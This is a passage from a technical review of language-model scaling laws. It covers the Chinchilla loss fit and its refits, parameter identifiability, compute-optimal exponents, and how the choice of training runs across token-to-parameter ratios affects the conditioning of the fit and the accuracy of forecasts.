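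They used three approaches. One was to train models of fixed sizes on varying numbers of tokens. Another, the isoFLOP method, was to train models of many sizes on the same compute budget and look for the size with the lowest loss. The last was to fit the additive law to all the runs together. They concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, and they trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on about 20 tokens per parameter. Their fitted law was

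L(N, D) = 1.6934 + 406.4·N^(−0.3392) + 410.7·D^(−0.2849)

The published paper rounds the exponents to 0.34 and 0.28; the longer figures come from comments in its source file. These numbers are now mainly of historical interest, because they are not the best fit to the runs.

### The runs recovered from a figure

Hoffmann and colleagues did not release a table of their losses, so Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024) recovered 245 runs from a scatter plot, reading each run's size and compute from its position and its loss from its colour. The colour scale has 256 shades, which limits the precision of each loss to about 0.01. They excluded five runs with very little data for their size (under 0.4 tokens per parameter), whose losses were up to 70% higher than those of runs with similar compute. They refitted the law to the remaining 240 runs and estimated standard errors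 from 4,000 bootstrap resamples. An appendix repeats the fit with all 245 runs.

| Parameter | Hoffmann and colleagues | Refit, 240 runs (standard error) | Refit, 245 runs (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) | 1.89 (0.044) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) | 463.3 (145.0) |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) | 0.345 (0.018) |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 (1293.23) | 12530 (61650) |
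| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) | 0.452 (0.054) |
| β/(α + β), as published | 0.454 | 0.5126 (0.02) | 0.512 (0.032) |

In the 240-run refit, B is five times as large as before, but the change is not statistically significant. The floor E changes by only 7%, but that change is significant (p = 2.6 × 10^(−6)).

B is hard to determine because it is the value of the data term at D = 1, a training set of one token, and a typical run uses about ten orders of magnitude more. If the data mainly fix the size of the term near D = 10^10, ln B rises with β along a line like the one described in the first section, with a slope of ln(10^10), or 23. A standard error of 0.02 in β therefore makes ln B uncertain by about 0.46, which is a factor of 1.6 in B. This accounts for most of the 62% standard error in the table.

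### How the floor offsets the data term

Although B differs fivefold between the two fits, their data terms are much closer at D = 10^10: 0.581 with the 2022 parameters and 0.458 with the 240-run refit. The difference between the two floors almost exactly offsets the remaining gap of 0.123, so the floor plus the data term is 2.275 in one fit and 2.276 in the other. The table gives this sum for larger amounts of data.

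| D (tokens) | 2022 parameters | Refit, 240 runs | Refit, 245 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^10 | 2.275 | 2.276 | 2.27 |
| 10^11 | 1.995 | 2.015 | 2.02 |
| 10^12 | 1.850 | 1.902 | 1.94 |
| 10^13 | 1.775 | 1.854 | 1.91 |

The largest training set among the recovered runs has 3.2 × 10^11 tokens. At 10^13 tokens, about thirty times as many, the first two forecasts differ by 0.08, or about 4% of the loss. The size terms stay within 0.01 of each other at 10^8, 10^9 and 10^10 parameters, so they add little to this difference, and nearly all the compensation is between E, B and β.

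The refit is better than the 2022 fit, however. At 3 × 10^11 tokens the two already differ by 0.035, more than the error in reading the colours. Besiroglu and colleagues also compared their likelihoods, which measure how probable each fit makes the observed losses. The log-likelihood is 42 units higher for the refit than for the unrounded 2022 parameters, a decisive gap for a law with five parameters. The 2022 parameters therefore lie close to the valley of good fits but not at its lowest part.

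Rounding has an even larger effect. Using the exponents as printed in the paper lowers the log-likelihood by another 276. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 raises the data term at 10^11 tokens by 13%, because the exponent applies to a very large number. A published fit therefore needs more digits than the standard errors alone would suggest.

### The compute-optimal exponent

Most users of the law want the best model size for a given budget, which depends on different combinations of the parameters. Training compute is roughly C = 6ND. Substituting D = C/(6N) into the law and setting the derivative with respect to ln N to zero gives

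α·A·N^(−α) = β·B·D^(−β)

At the optimum, a 1% increase in size and a 1% increase in data reduce the loss equally. Substituting for D again and solving for N gives

N_opt = [α·A / (β·B)]^(1/(α+β)) · (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

The best model size therefore grows as C^a with a = β/(α + β), and the best amount of data grows as C^(1−a). The floor does not affect the optimum, and the coefficients affect its level but not its growth rate.

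The 240-run refit gives a = 0.513 with a standard error of 0.018, or 3.5% of the estimate, compared with 62% for B. This agrees with the other two approaches, which found that model size and data should grow equally. The 2022 exponents give a = 0.456 (Hoffmann and colleagues reported 0.454), which implies that the optimal model size grows more slowly than the optimal amount of data. At Chinchilla's compute budget, the unrounded 2022 fit implies about 59 tokens per parameter (Besiroglu and colleagues put it at about 70), and the refit implies about 18. The additive law's apparent conflict with Chinchilla's ratio of 20 came from the parameter estimates.

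The exponent a is stable only within limits. For the fit that includes the five outliers, Besiroglu and colleagues list a as 0.512, but the exponents they list beside it, 0.345 and 0.452, give 0.567. The same parameters put the optimum at Chinchilla's budget near 6 tokens per parameter, while the appendix lists 25.6. Even with the calculated value, a changes by only a tenth while B grows sixfold, but that change is enough to alter the advice for large budgets.

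The recommended ratio of tokens to parameters is also less certain than the exponent, because it depends on the coefficients and small errors in a accumulate over many factors of ten in compute. Besiroglu and colleagues find that their fit is compatible with 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for budgets of 10^26 operations or more.

### Why the reported interval was so narrow

Hoffmann and colleagues reported a confidence interval for a of 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues used their own standard error to calculate an 80% interval about 50 times as wide. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval as narrow as the reported one would take about 2,500 times as many runs, or 600,000.

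A second reconstruction makes it unlikely that errors in reading the colours widened the recalculated interval. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, decoded 115 runs from another figure in the Chinchilla paper, which shows loss on an axis rather than by colour. Their program reads the drawing coordinates stored in the file and is typically accurate to three or four significant figures. They refitted the law to resampled copies of the data and found an interval about 0.045 wide around a central estimate of 0.50.

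There are two proposed explanations for the narrow interval. One came from a lead author on the 2022 paper, who traced it to the fitting program after the reanalysis appeared. The team had averaged the fitting errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the error, and any improvement in it, hundreds of times smaller. The program therefore stopped before reaching the best fit, both in the original fit and in the bootstrap refits. The refits barely moved from their starting values, so they all gave nearly the same answer.

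Sun and Xiao offer a different explanation. They could reproduce the narrow interval by starting every bootstrap refit from the converged solution for the full data, a common shortcut, instead of fitting each resample independently.

Early stopping is the better explanation because it also accounts for the poor parameter estimates. Starting the refits from the original solution cannot explain why that solution had not converged. It should not narrow the interval by itself either, since an optimizer that runs to convergence will move from its starting point to the best fit for each resample. In a long, flat valley, however, an optimizer may stop near its starting point, so the shortcut probably narrows the interval by causing early stopping. Besiroglu and colleagues also skipped the large grid of starting points in their bootstrap, but their optimizer converged and they still obtained a wide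 interval.

### Parameters that move together

Choshen and colleagues found three combinations that explain 99.49% of the variance in the five parameters. The first section left open whether these combinations reflect real regularities or estimation error. The Chinchilla fits all describe the same experiment, so they show what estimation error alone can produce.

From the 2022 parameters to the 240-run refit, ln B rises by 1.62 and β by 0.081, a slope of 20.1. Adding the five outliers raises ln B by another 1.79 and β by 0.086, a slope of 20.8. The three fits lie almost on a straight line, even though they all describe the same model family. The slopes are roughly the natural logarithms of 5 × 10^8 and 10^9 tokens, towards the lower end of the data. Estimation problems alone can therefore produce the kind of line that Choshen and colleagues saw.

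They cannot explain everything in that comparison. The relationship between B and β is different for four families trained with several passes over the same data, and an encoder-decoder model (one with separate networks for reading the input and writing the output) also differs from the rest. These exceptions suggest real differences in how the families use data.

Choshen and colleagues also took A and α from earlier work and fitted only the other parameters, which removes one of the two flat directions. For OLMo, an open model family, this predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 1% from the training record of a 1-billion-parameter model. For OPT, also open, forecasts from models of 8.7, 13 and 30 billion parameters missed the loss of the 175-billion-parameter model by 37%, 25% and 15%. A borrowed size term that works well for one family can predict poorly for another,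 especially over a long extrapolation.

### Errors in the model sizes

The fits above all take the parameter counts N as given. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that these counts are ambiguous. They used a standard formula to recalculate the size of each of the 50 listed models from its architecture. Every result differed from the published size, by 7.4% on average and by up to 15.2%. A modified formula, which counts five blocks of attention weights per layer instead of four, matched 44 of the 50 published sizes.

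The five fitted parameters are not meaningfully different across these three sets of sizes. The best ratio stays near 20 tokens per parameter, changing by only about one token per parameter for each tenfold increase in compute.

Schaeffer and colleagues then distorted the sizes on purpose to see what would change the result. Multiplying every N by a constant c has an easily predicted effect, because

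A·N^(−α) = (A·c^α)·(cN)^(−α)

The fitted A changes by a factor of c^α, and α stays the same. The recommended ratio changes but still does not vary much with compute. Random errors in the sizes mostly make all the estimates less certain.

Adding a constant c to every N distorts the fit more, because it changes the shape of the size term. When c is positive, a 1% increase in the true size N raises N + c by only N/(N + c) percent, so the fit needs a larger exponent to produce the same fall in loss. The effect is greatest for the smallest models. As c went from minus 40 million to plus 40 million, the fitted α rose from 0.199 to 0.481 and the floor rose from 1.565 to 1.897. The floor and the exponent also rose together in the single-variable fits of the previous section. The data term showed no systematic change.

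This affects training advice, because the best ratio of tokens to parameters varies with compute, C, as C^((α−β)/(α+β)). With β at 0.366, the lowest α makes the ratio halve for each tenfold increase in compute, while the highest makes it grow by 37%. Stretching or compressing the range of model sizes on a logarithmic scale has a similar effect, because raising N to the power s divides the fitted α by s.

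Adding a constant of 40 million is an extreme distortion, since the smallest model has only 42 million parameters, but smaller errors of this kind are plausible. The token embedding table accounts for about 16 million of that model's parameters, and studies have differed on whether to count it. The known ambiguity in the Chinchilla sizes therefore doesn't overturn the near-equal growth of size and data, but a slow trend in the best ratio could come from how researchers count parameters. All the tests assume the additive formula, so they don't cover the case where the formula itself is incomplete.

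### An overfitting term that acts as a second data term

Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, extend the law to cases where data is scarce and models see the same examples repeatedly. They distinguish the number of unique examples D from the total number seen T, counting repeats, and write

L(N, D, T) = E + (L₀ − E)·h / (1 + h)

h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/D^δ

The quantity h measures how far the model is from the floor. Its three terms represent too few parameters, too little training, and overfitting, which occurs when a large model memorizes a small dataset. L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing and treats every token as equally likely. For the Chinchilla vocabulary, it is ln 32,000, or 10.37. When h is small, h/(1 + h) is close to h, so without the overfitting term the formula reduces to the additive law.

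The Chinchilla runs used each example only once, so T equals D. The training term is then b/D^β and the overfitting term is c·N^γ/D^δ. The fitted γ is 0.013, which makes N^γ nearly constant, so the overfitting term is also nearly a power law in D. The fitted exponents are δ = 0.182 for the overfitting term and β = 1.295 for the training term.

At the centre of the data (0.87 billion parameters and 15.8 billion tokens), the overfitting term supplies 64% of h and the training term only about 1%. Single-pass runs can't distinguish the overfitting term from the ordinary data term, so the overfitting term fills the ordinary term's role in this fit, and its 64% share doesn't mean that most of the reducible loss came from overfitting. If γ were exactly zero, swapping the two terms' coefficients and exponents would not change any prediction.

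The 95% bootstrap intervals are wide as a result, running from 0.08 to 5.10 for δ, from 0.11 to 5.11 for β, and from 0.42 to 1.88 for the floor, whose best estimate is 1.459. Without the size term, and with N^γ held at its central value, the fitted law gives a loss of 2.29 at 10^10 tokens, close to the 2.28 of the simpler fits. At 10^13 tokens it gives 1.70, while the 240-run refit gives 1.85. A slowly falling term has replaced part of the floor, as in the optimizer study in the previous section.

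Despite these wide intervals, the extended law predicts held-out Chinchilla runs better than the additive one. When Bryant and Liu left out the tenth of the runs that used the most compute, the extended law's typical error on them was 0.8%, compared with 2.3% for the additive law. The improvement is good evidence that the additive law's five parameters miss some of the shape of the loss surface, but it doesn't support the overfitting interpretation, because any formula with a second data term might do as well.

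Runs that repeat their data can separate the terms. Fitting 232 training runs by Muennighoff and colleagues, most of which repeat data, narrows the interval for β to 0.82–1.09 and the interval for δ to 0.69–1.61. More single-pass runs would help much less, because they would again vary T and D together.

### A coupling between size and data

The additive law also assumes that the benefit of a larger model does not depend on the amount of data. In mathematical terms, the mixed derivative ∂²L/∂N∂D is zero. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, estimated this derivative directly from Farseer, a public collection of 404 training runs, without assuming a scaling law. It was different from zero across the whole range and mostly negative, which means that extra parameters help more when there is more data. They propose

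L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

With k = 1 this is the additive law, and with k below 1 the mixed derivative is negative. On Farseer the best k is 0.41, and the fitted floor drops from 0.45 to 0.03.

The lower floor follows from the formula. For a very large model, only the data term remains inside the brackets, so the loss becomes B^k·D^(−kβ) + E. The effective exponent kβ is 0.16 on Farseer, compared with 0.24 in the additive fit. A slower decline needs a lower floor to match the same losses. Videau and colleagues recognize this trade-off and do not conclude that the floor vanishes, since none of their runs is large enough for the loss to level off.

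The coupling is weaker on the 245 Chinchilla runs, with k = 0.77. The fitted floor is 1.85, compared with 1.91 for the additive fit. Including the coupling lowers the average forecast error from 0.63% to 0.51% for the largest datasets but raises it from 1.16% to 1.28% for the largest models, so these runs give little reason to prefer either formula.

The estimates are less precise than they look. Videau and colleagues report k as 0.77 ± 0.06 and the additive B as 13,000 ± 3,000, where the ranges show how much the fits vary across five overlapping subsets of the data. Subsets that share most of their runs give similar answers even where the data leave a parameter poorly determined. Besiroglu and colleagues found almost the same B, but with a bootstrap standard error of 61,650, about twenty times the ± 3,000 from the subsets.

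The case for the coupling is stronger on the 134 runs that Videau and colleagues trained themselves. The coupling reduces the average error from 5.2% to 0.7% on three much larger runs, which lie beyond the fitted ranges of both model size and data. When they fitted only the lowest-compute runs along the two edges of the grid, the error was 14.6% without the coupling and 1.2% with it. The second comparison is less convincing because the additive fit returned A = 10,000, the upper limit of the search, for every subset. The coupled fit also stopped at its limit, which was higher, at 10 million. A parameter at a search limit appears perfectly determined, and the limit may have made the additive forecasts worse.

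The additive and coupled laws have the same formula for the best model size. It does not include k, because raising the sum to a positive power and adding a constant does not move the lowest point for a given budget. But fitting k changes the other four parameters. On Farseer, extrapolated to 2 × 10^25 operations, the additive law gives about 380 tokens per parameter and the coupled law gives between 20 and 40. On the runs by Videau and colleagues, the coupled law's best ratio of tokens to parameters rises with compute instead of falling, so the direction of the trend does not carry over between datasets.

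### Finding the optimum with parabolas

The isoFLOP method avoids the five-parameter fit. At each compute budget, the analyst fits a parabola to the loss as a function of ln N and takes its lowest point as the best model size. A power law fitted to these sizes gives the exponent a. The floor cannot distort the result, because adding a constant to every loss moves the parabola up or down but leaves the best model size unchanged.

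The parabola is only an approximation, though, and Czech and colleagues (2026) found that it biases the estimated optimum. The reason is visible in the additive law. Let x be the distance from the true optimum in ln N. At a fixed budget the loss is proportional, apart from a constant, to

e^(−αx)/α + e^(βx)/β

The third derivative of this curve at x = 0 is β² − α², so one side is steeper than the other unless the exponents are equal. A parabola is symmetric, so fitting one to a lopsided curve puts the parabola's lowest point on the flatter side of the curve's minimum.

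A parabola fitted to nine noise-free runs generated with the 2022 parameters puts the optimal size 3.5% too high when the runs are evenly spaced on a log scale from a tenth of the optimum to ten times it. If the runs at every budget are centred on the optimum in this way, the percentage error is the same at each budget, so the exponent a is unaffected.

Suppose instead that every budget uses the same nine sizes, while the true optimum rises from a third of the central size to three times that size as compute grows about 120-fold. The parabola's estimate of the optimum is then 2.3% too high at the smallest budget and 2.0% too low at the largest, which lowers the estimate of a by 0.009. That is nine times the width of the interval originally reported for the additive law, but only a fifth of the width of the recalculated interval.

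Using a narrower range of sizes reduces the bias but makes the result more sensitive to noise, because the loss is nearly flat around the optimum. Spacing the nine runs from a third of the best size to three times the best size reduces the 3.5% error to about 0.8%. But for an optimum at 1 billion parameters, independent errors of 0.01 in the losses make the estimated best size uncertain by about 6%, compared with 3% for the wider range.

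## Training runs at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters

The Chinchilla runs covered ratios from about 0.04 to 341 tokens per parameter, but many later studies cover far fewer ratios. After Hoffmann and colleagues recommended about 20 tokens per parameter, developers began to train families of models at a single ratio, so D = kN with a fixed k. Cerebras-GPT, a family of models from 111 million to 13 billion parameters, uses k = 20. DataDecide, a suite of models for comparing training datasets, uses k = 100.

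Training every model at the same ratio of tokens to parameters is a sensible way to build a model family. No model gets far too much or too little data for its size, and the small models are scaled-down versions of the large one the developer wants to forecast. But Kricheli and colleagues point out that this is a rule for training one model, not for estimating a scaling law. Runs at one ratio provide very little information about how much of the loss comes from limited model size and how much from limited data.

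### Two terms on one line

Substituting D = kN into the additive law gives

L(N, kN) = E + A·N^(−α) + B·k^(−β)·N^(−β)

Both terms are now powers of N. The data term divided by the size term is

(B·k^(−β) / A)·N^(α−β)

so only the exponent gap, α − β, makes one term change relative to the other. With the published exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, a hundredfold increase in N changes this ratio by a factor of 100^0.06, or 1.32. Over the same range, the size term falls by a factor of 4.8 and the data term by a factor of 3.6. The refitted exponents in the previous section, 0.348 and 0.366, are closer still, and with them the ratio changes by only about 9%.

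The table shows how much freedom this leaves by comparing two laws with the same exponents, 0.34 and 0.28. The first has E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7. The second has a lower floor, E = 1.65, with A halved to 203.2 and B raised to 582.

| Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Loss, original law | Loss, altered law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^8 | 20 | 3.486 | 3.484 |
| 10^9 | 20 | 2.580 | 2.586 |
| 10^10 | 20 | 2.133 | 2.129 |
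| 10^9 | 1 | 3.284 | 3.583 |
| 10^9 | 400 | 2.276 | 2.155 |

At 20 tokens per parameter, the two laws differ by at most 0.006 at these sizes, which is well within the noise of a typical training run. At 1 and 400 tokens per parameter, they differ by 0.30 and 0.12.

The two laws differ even more in the best training ratio they imply. For the compute that a billion-parameter model uses at 20 tokens per parameter, the best ratio is 41 tokens per parameter under the original law and about 1,200 under the altered law. Finding the best ratio requires comparing models of different sizes at the same compute. Those models lie on a curve that crosses the line D = kN, so the comparison depends on the split that the runs cannot determine.

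### The inverse-square rule

Kricheli and colleagues work out how the problem grows as the exponents get closer. Their analysis starts from the two columns of the Jacobian that belong to A and B. On the line D = kN, the entries for run i are

∂L/∂A = N_i^(−α)
∂L/∂B = k^(−β)·N_i^(−α)·N_i^(α−β)

The second column is the first one multiplied by a constant and by N_i^(α−β), which hardly varies. The product of the two eigenvalues of JᵀJ for this pair is its determinant,

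det = k^(−2β)·(Σ N_i^(−2α))²·Var_w(N^(α−β))

where Var_w is a variance across the runs that weights each run in proportion to N_i^(−2α). If the gap ε = |α − β| is small, N^(α−β) is approximately 1 + (α−β)·ln N, so the variance is approximately ε²·Var_w(ln N). The sum of the eigenvalues stays roughly constant as ε shrinks. The smaller eigenvalue must therefore shrink as ε², and the condition number grows as 1/ε². Halving the gap makes it four times as large.

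The formula also shows why a wider range of model sizes helps less than one might expect. With α = 0.34, a model with 100 million parameters has 23 times the weight of one with 10 billion, so the smallest models dominate the variance.

Kricheli and colleagues find a condition number between 1,000 and 10,000 for A and B at a gap of 0.06, using the 14 model sizes in their experiment. That calculation treats the exponents and the floor as known. When all five parameters are free, the exponents add a second poorly determined direction, and the condition number of the whole fit grows as 1/ε⁶, a faster rate that was found numerically rather than by proof.

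Kricheli and colleagues prove that the confidence interval for A, relative to the interval for the two terms' combined coefficient, widens at least in proportion to 1/ε. At a gap of 0.06, the proven lower bound on the ratio of their widths is only 0.16, which is too low to show that the interval for A is wider. The ratio they calculate for the actual five-parameter fit is around 10,000.

### What one ratio can identify

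If the exponents are equal, the two terms merge:

L(N) = ψ·N^(−α) + E, with ψ = A + B·k^(−α)

The reduced law has three parameters, so runs at three different sizes are enough in principle to determine them. The gap between exponents no longer affects the conditioning of the fit, because only one power law is left. But the fit still has the same uncertainty about the loss floor as the single-variable fits.

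The reduced law works well even when the two exponents differ slightly. Fitting it to the three noise-free losses of the original law at 20 tokens per parameter gives a floor of 1.70 and an exponent of 0.307, which lies between the two true exponents. At the same ratio and 10^12 parameters, a hundred times as many as in the largest run, its forecast is within 0.003 of the original law. The fit cannot be used to forecast losses at any other ratio, because ψ changes with k.

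DataDecide's developers fitted a one-variable law in compute to their runs at 100 tokens per parameter, and also tried a five-parameter law in N and D. According to Kricheli and colleagues, the first law predicted the results of the 1-billion-parameter models with an error of 6.5%, and the second with an error of 230.8%. The runs barely constrained the second law's extra parameters.

### Other fitting losses and extra terms

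Changing the fitting criterion does not restore the missing information. Weighted least squares, for example, multiplies each row of the Jacobian by a factor that depends on the run. Both columns get the same factor in each row, so if they were nearly proportional before, they remain so. Kricheli and colleagues extend the inverse-square result to any smooth criterion whose weights have an upper limit and a lower limit above zero. This covers fits to the logarithm of the loss. It also covers the robust criterion from the first section, as long as the errors stay in the range where that criterion squares them.

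Adding a term for the interaction between size and data makes matters worse. On the line D = kN, a term of the form F·N^(−γ)·D^(−δ) becomes

F·k^(−δ)·N^(−(γ+δ))

which is a third power of N. If its exponent is close to the other two, there are now three nearly proportional columns, and two directions in parameter space are poorly determined instead of one.

Videau and colleagues' coupled law has a similar problem. It raises the sum of the size and data terms to a power, here called q because k now stands for the ratio. If the size and data exponents are equal, the loss above the floor at a fixed ratio is ψ^q·N^(−qα), so the runs determine the product qα but not q or α separately. The evidence for the coupling came from grids that varied size and data separately, and runs at one ratio could not have provided it.

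### How far apart the ratios need to be

Adding runs at a second ratio of tokens to parameters separates the two terms much more effectively than training larger models at the first ratio. Moving from 20 to 400 tokens per parameter at a fixed model size changes one term relative to the other by a factor of 20^0.28, or 2.31. A hundredfold change in model size at a fixed number of tokens per parameter changes it by a factor of only 1.32.

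Kricheli and colleagues turn this into a threshold that a developer can check before training anything. Suppose the design uses K ratios k₁, …, k_K, with the same model sizes at each. For each ratio, calculate x = k^(−β). The design passes if

V ≥ τ, with V = the variance of the x values and τ = (1 + the mean of x²)² / κ

where κ is the largest acceptable condition number for A and B. Kricheli and colleagues use 100 as their standard target.

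For 20 and 400 tokens per parameter and β = 0.28, the two values of x are 0.432 and 0.187. Their variance V is the square of half their difference, 0.0151. The mean of their squares is 0.111, so τ is 1.111²/100, or 0.0123. V/τ is 1.22, and the design passes. For 20 and 100 tokens per parameter, the second x is 0.275, which lowers V to 0.0061. τ is then 0.0128 and V/τ is 0.48, so the design fails. With a single ratio, V is zero, so the design fails for any target.

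If the lower ratio is 20, the upper one must be at least 13.4 times as high, or about 270, to pass at this exponent. Adding ratios in between does not help much and can lower V/τ, because it brings the average x closer to the middle. An intermediate ratio is still useful for checking the formula, since two ratios alone cannot show whether the data term follows a power law.

### Why the planned runs need an exact check

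The threshold is an approximation for when the gap between the exponents α and β approaches zero, so it treats N^(α−β) as 1. With a gap of 0.06, this factor is between 2.6 and 3.5 for models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. This mainly rescales the column for B, which changes the condition number. The table compares the approximation with the exact condition number that Kricheli and colleagues calculate for ten of their model sizes.

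| Tokens per parameter | V/τ | Condition number from the threshold formula | Exact condition number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 400 | 1.22 | 82 | 27 |
| 20 and 100 | 0.48 | 208 | 80 |
| 1 and 5 | 1.13 | 88 | 148 |

The second design meets the target of 100 despite failing the threshold, and the third does the reverse. Across 432 designs with two ratios, the exact value was between 0.06 and 3.4 times the approximate one. Kricheli and colleagues therefore use the threshold only as a first screen and make the final decision using the exact value.

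The exponents assumed for this check can change its conclusion. For a plan of 20 runs between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, split between 20 and 100 tokens per parameter, the exact condition number is 55 if α is 0.41 and β is 0.35, but 203 if both are 0.35.

The condition number also depends on how the analyst writes the law. Droppo and Elibol, who studied speech models, proposed a law that becomes the additive law when one of its exponents is 1, but with the size term written as (N_C/N)^γ instead of A·N^(−γ). For the design with 20 and 400 tokens per parameter, the condition number is 27 for A and B but 27,186 for the corresponding pair in their notation, although the function and the runs are the same. A target of 100 is therefore meaningful only if the analyst states which parameters and units the law uses.

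Runs at several ratios can also fail to separate A from B. If every run satisfies D^(−β) = c·N^(−α) for some constant c, the two columns are exactly proportional, however many ratios the runs cover. Compute-optimal models satisfy this relation, because the condition for the optimum in the previous section was α·A·N^(−α) = β·B·D^(−β). A developer who trained every model at its optimal size would therefore get a different ratio for each one and still be unable to separate A from B. Training the same model sizes at every ratio prevents this.

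The need for extreme ratios competes with the budget, although less than it might seem. Compute is roughly 6kN², so a model with 100 million parameters at 400 tokens per parameter costs a fifth as much as a model with 1 billion at 20. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) describes a design that makes a different compromise. It has 117 runs between 0.2 and 3.8 billion parameters, spread over size, data and their ratio, and leaves out the highest and lowest ratios of a larger earlier grid to save compute. Those are also the runs that contribute most to V. (Another option is to choose the runs one at a time, as *Spend Less, Fit Better* (2026) proposes.)

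### Published designs

Kricheli and colleagues screened 206 papers and found 24 that fit a law in both model size and data and describe their runs well enough to check. With a target condition number of 100, 11 of the designs pass and 13 fail. Three of the failures use a single ratio of tokens to parameters, and nine of the other ten have approximate condition numbers between 120 and 380. In those nine, the split between size and data is weakly determined, but the fits still have some use.

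A recommended ratio of tokens to parameters can depend on the split. One paper whose design fails recommended 192 tokens per parameter after fitting runs with only 10 to 60. The OLMo ladder, whose design also fails, covered 20 to 200 tokens per parameter and predicted the task loss of a 7-billion-parameter model at 571 with an error of 5.2%. A failing design can therefore still give a good prediction outside its range of ratios.

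A set of runs can pass the condition-number test and still yield incorrect parameters. The Chinchilla runs pass easily, with a condition number of about 18, but the 2022 fit to them stopped too early.

### An experiment with 1,900 small models

Kricheli and colleagues prove that varying N and D separately gives a lower expected error than training all runs at a single ratio, when the test runs include other ratios. The proof assumes that the formula is correct, that the noise is small, independent and Gaussian, and that the exponent gap approaches zero. If the training runs use several fixed ratios instead, the errors of the two designs stay within a constant factor of each other as the gap shrinks, but the theorem does not establish which is smaller.

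The main experiment tested several ratios by training about 1,900 transformers, with 5 million to 77 million parameters, on five text collections. One design used twelve ratios, all between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. The other crossed ten model sizes with twelve dataset sizes from about 10 million to 276 million tokens, which gave ratios from roughly 0.2 to 55. The two designs had similar numbers of runs.

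They fitted four laws to the runs: the additive law, its extension to repeated data by Muennighoff and colleagues, the law of Droppo and Elibol, and an older law by Kaplan and colleagues,

L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

which has no floor. They then compared the forecasts on held-out runs with larger models, more data or both.

The design with a narrow range of ratios fit its own training runs better, explaining 98.5% of the variance compared with 95.3% for the two-dimensional design. On the held-out runs, the narrow design explained 83.7% and the two-dimensional design explained 93.2%. The typical forecast error was 0.237 for the narrow design and 0.156 for the two-dimensional design, which did better in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons.

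The 1,500 comparisons consist of 50 combinations of text collection, law and number of passes over the data, each repeated 30 times. The repeats use different random starting points for the fitting program but the same trained models, so they are not separate experiments. The two-dimensional design had the lower average error in 49 of the 50 combinations, which is still a strong result. The 95% interval of 96.4% to 98.0% accounts only for the randomness of the fitting program.

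The results also depend on which held-out runs are used. The test set combined runs that extend the fixed-ratio design with runs that extend the two-dimensional grid. On the runs that extend the grid, the two-dimensional design did better in 98.7% of comparisons. On the runs that extend the fixed-ratio design, it did better in 72.1%, and the two designs were about even on Wikipedia and RedPajama (a collection of web text). This fits the theory, because an error in the split between size and data matters less near the ratios used in the fit. In a preliminary test with ratios of 10 to 15, the two-dimensional design did better in 19 of 30 comparisons, which could be chance.

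On Wikipedia, after the last of three passes over the data, the additive law implies that the best model size grows with compute C as C^0.36 when fitted to the narrow design and as C^0.68 when fitted to the two-dimensional design. With a hundred times more compute, the first fit would mean training a model about 5 times as large, and the second a model about 23 times as large.

These exponents show how strongly the design can affect the answer, but the second may be wrong. Its fit puts the floor at zero, the lower limit of the search, and a zero floor is implausible for natural text. A smooth law in N and D may also describe the models poorly, because token embedding tables account for 67% to 99% of their parameters and their depth, which varies from 1 to 24 layers, does not track their size. The refitted Chinchilla runs gave an exponent of 0.51, almost midway between the two.

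### Forecast errors that conditioning does not explain

The results for the Kaplan law suggest that poor conditioning is not the only cause of poor forecasts. With its published exponents, the law has a gap of 0.20, and in the experiment it was the best conditioned of the three laws whose conditioning Kricheli and colleagues compared. Yet it gave the worst forecasts away from the fitted ratios, explaining 50% of the variance compared with 78% for the additive law.

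Kricheli and colleagues calculated that noise in the training losses alone would produce errors of 0.049 for the Kaplan law and 0.048 for the additive law. The actual errors were 0.366 and 0.242. They conclude that the Kaplan law's error is bias, meaning that the fitted curve has the wrong shape and would be wrong even without noise. In some of the fits, the program had also left the two coefficients at their random starting values and adjusted only the exponents.

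The additive law's error is five times what noise alone would produce, so bias may be important there too. But the calculation uses a linear approximation of the law, which may underestimate the effect of noise on a badly conditioned fit.

In a second test, Kricheli and colleagues compared designs with the same number of runs and the same ranges of model size and data. They paired each of the 4,095 non-empty subsets of the twelve ratios with a two-dimensional design. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the two-dimensional design won when the fixed-ratio subset was too poorly conditioned for the target, averaged over a wide range of targets.

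| Law | C4 | RedPajama | Wikipedia | Cosmopedia | peS2o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 77 | 79 | 88 | 52 | 47 |
| Droppo and Elibol | 62 | 67 | 66 | 46 | 46 |
| Kaplan | 92 | 87 | 80 | 72 | 71 |

The advantage is smaller than in the main experiment. On Cosmopedia (synthetic educational text) and peS2o (academic papers), it disappears for two of the three laws. Therefore, part of the 97.3% probably comes from the wider range of data in the original grid, not from its two-dimensional layout.

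With the 2022 Chinchilla parameters, the theory predicts a larger noise-driven error for the fixed-ratio design in only 5% of the usable pairs with two or more ratios. Kricheli and colleagues therefore treat the remaining advantage as an empirical finding that noise-driven error alone does not explain.

### Public training runs

The experiment's models are all tiny by current standards, so Kricheli and colleagues also reanalysed ten public releases of training losses, some of which include models with more than 10 billion parameters. Within groups of neighbouring model sizes, they held out the runs with the highest and lowest token-to-parameter ratios. They then fitted laws to subsets of the remaining runs whose ratios differed by at most a factor of two, and to two-dimensional subsets with the same number of runs.

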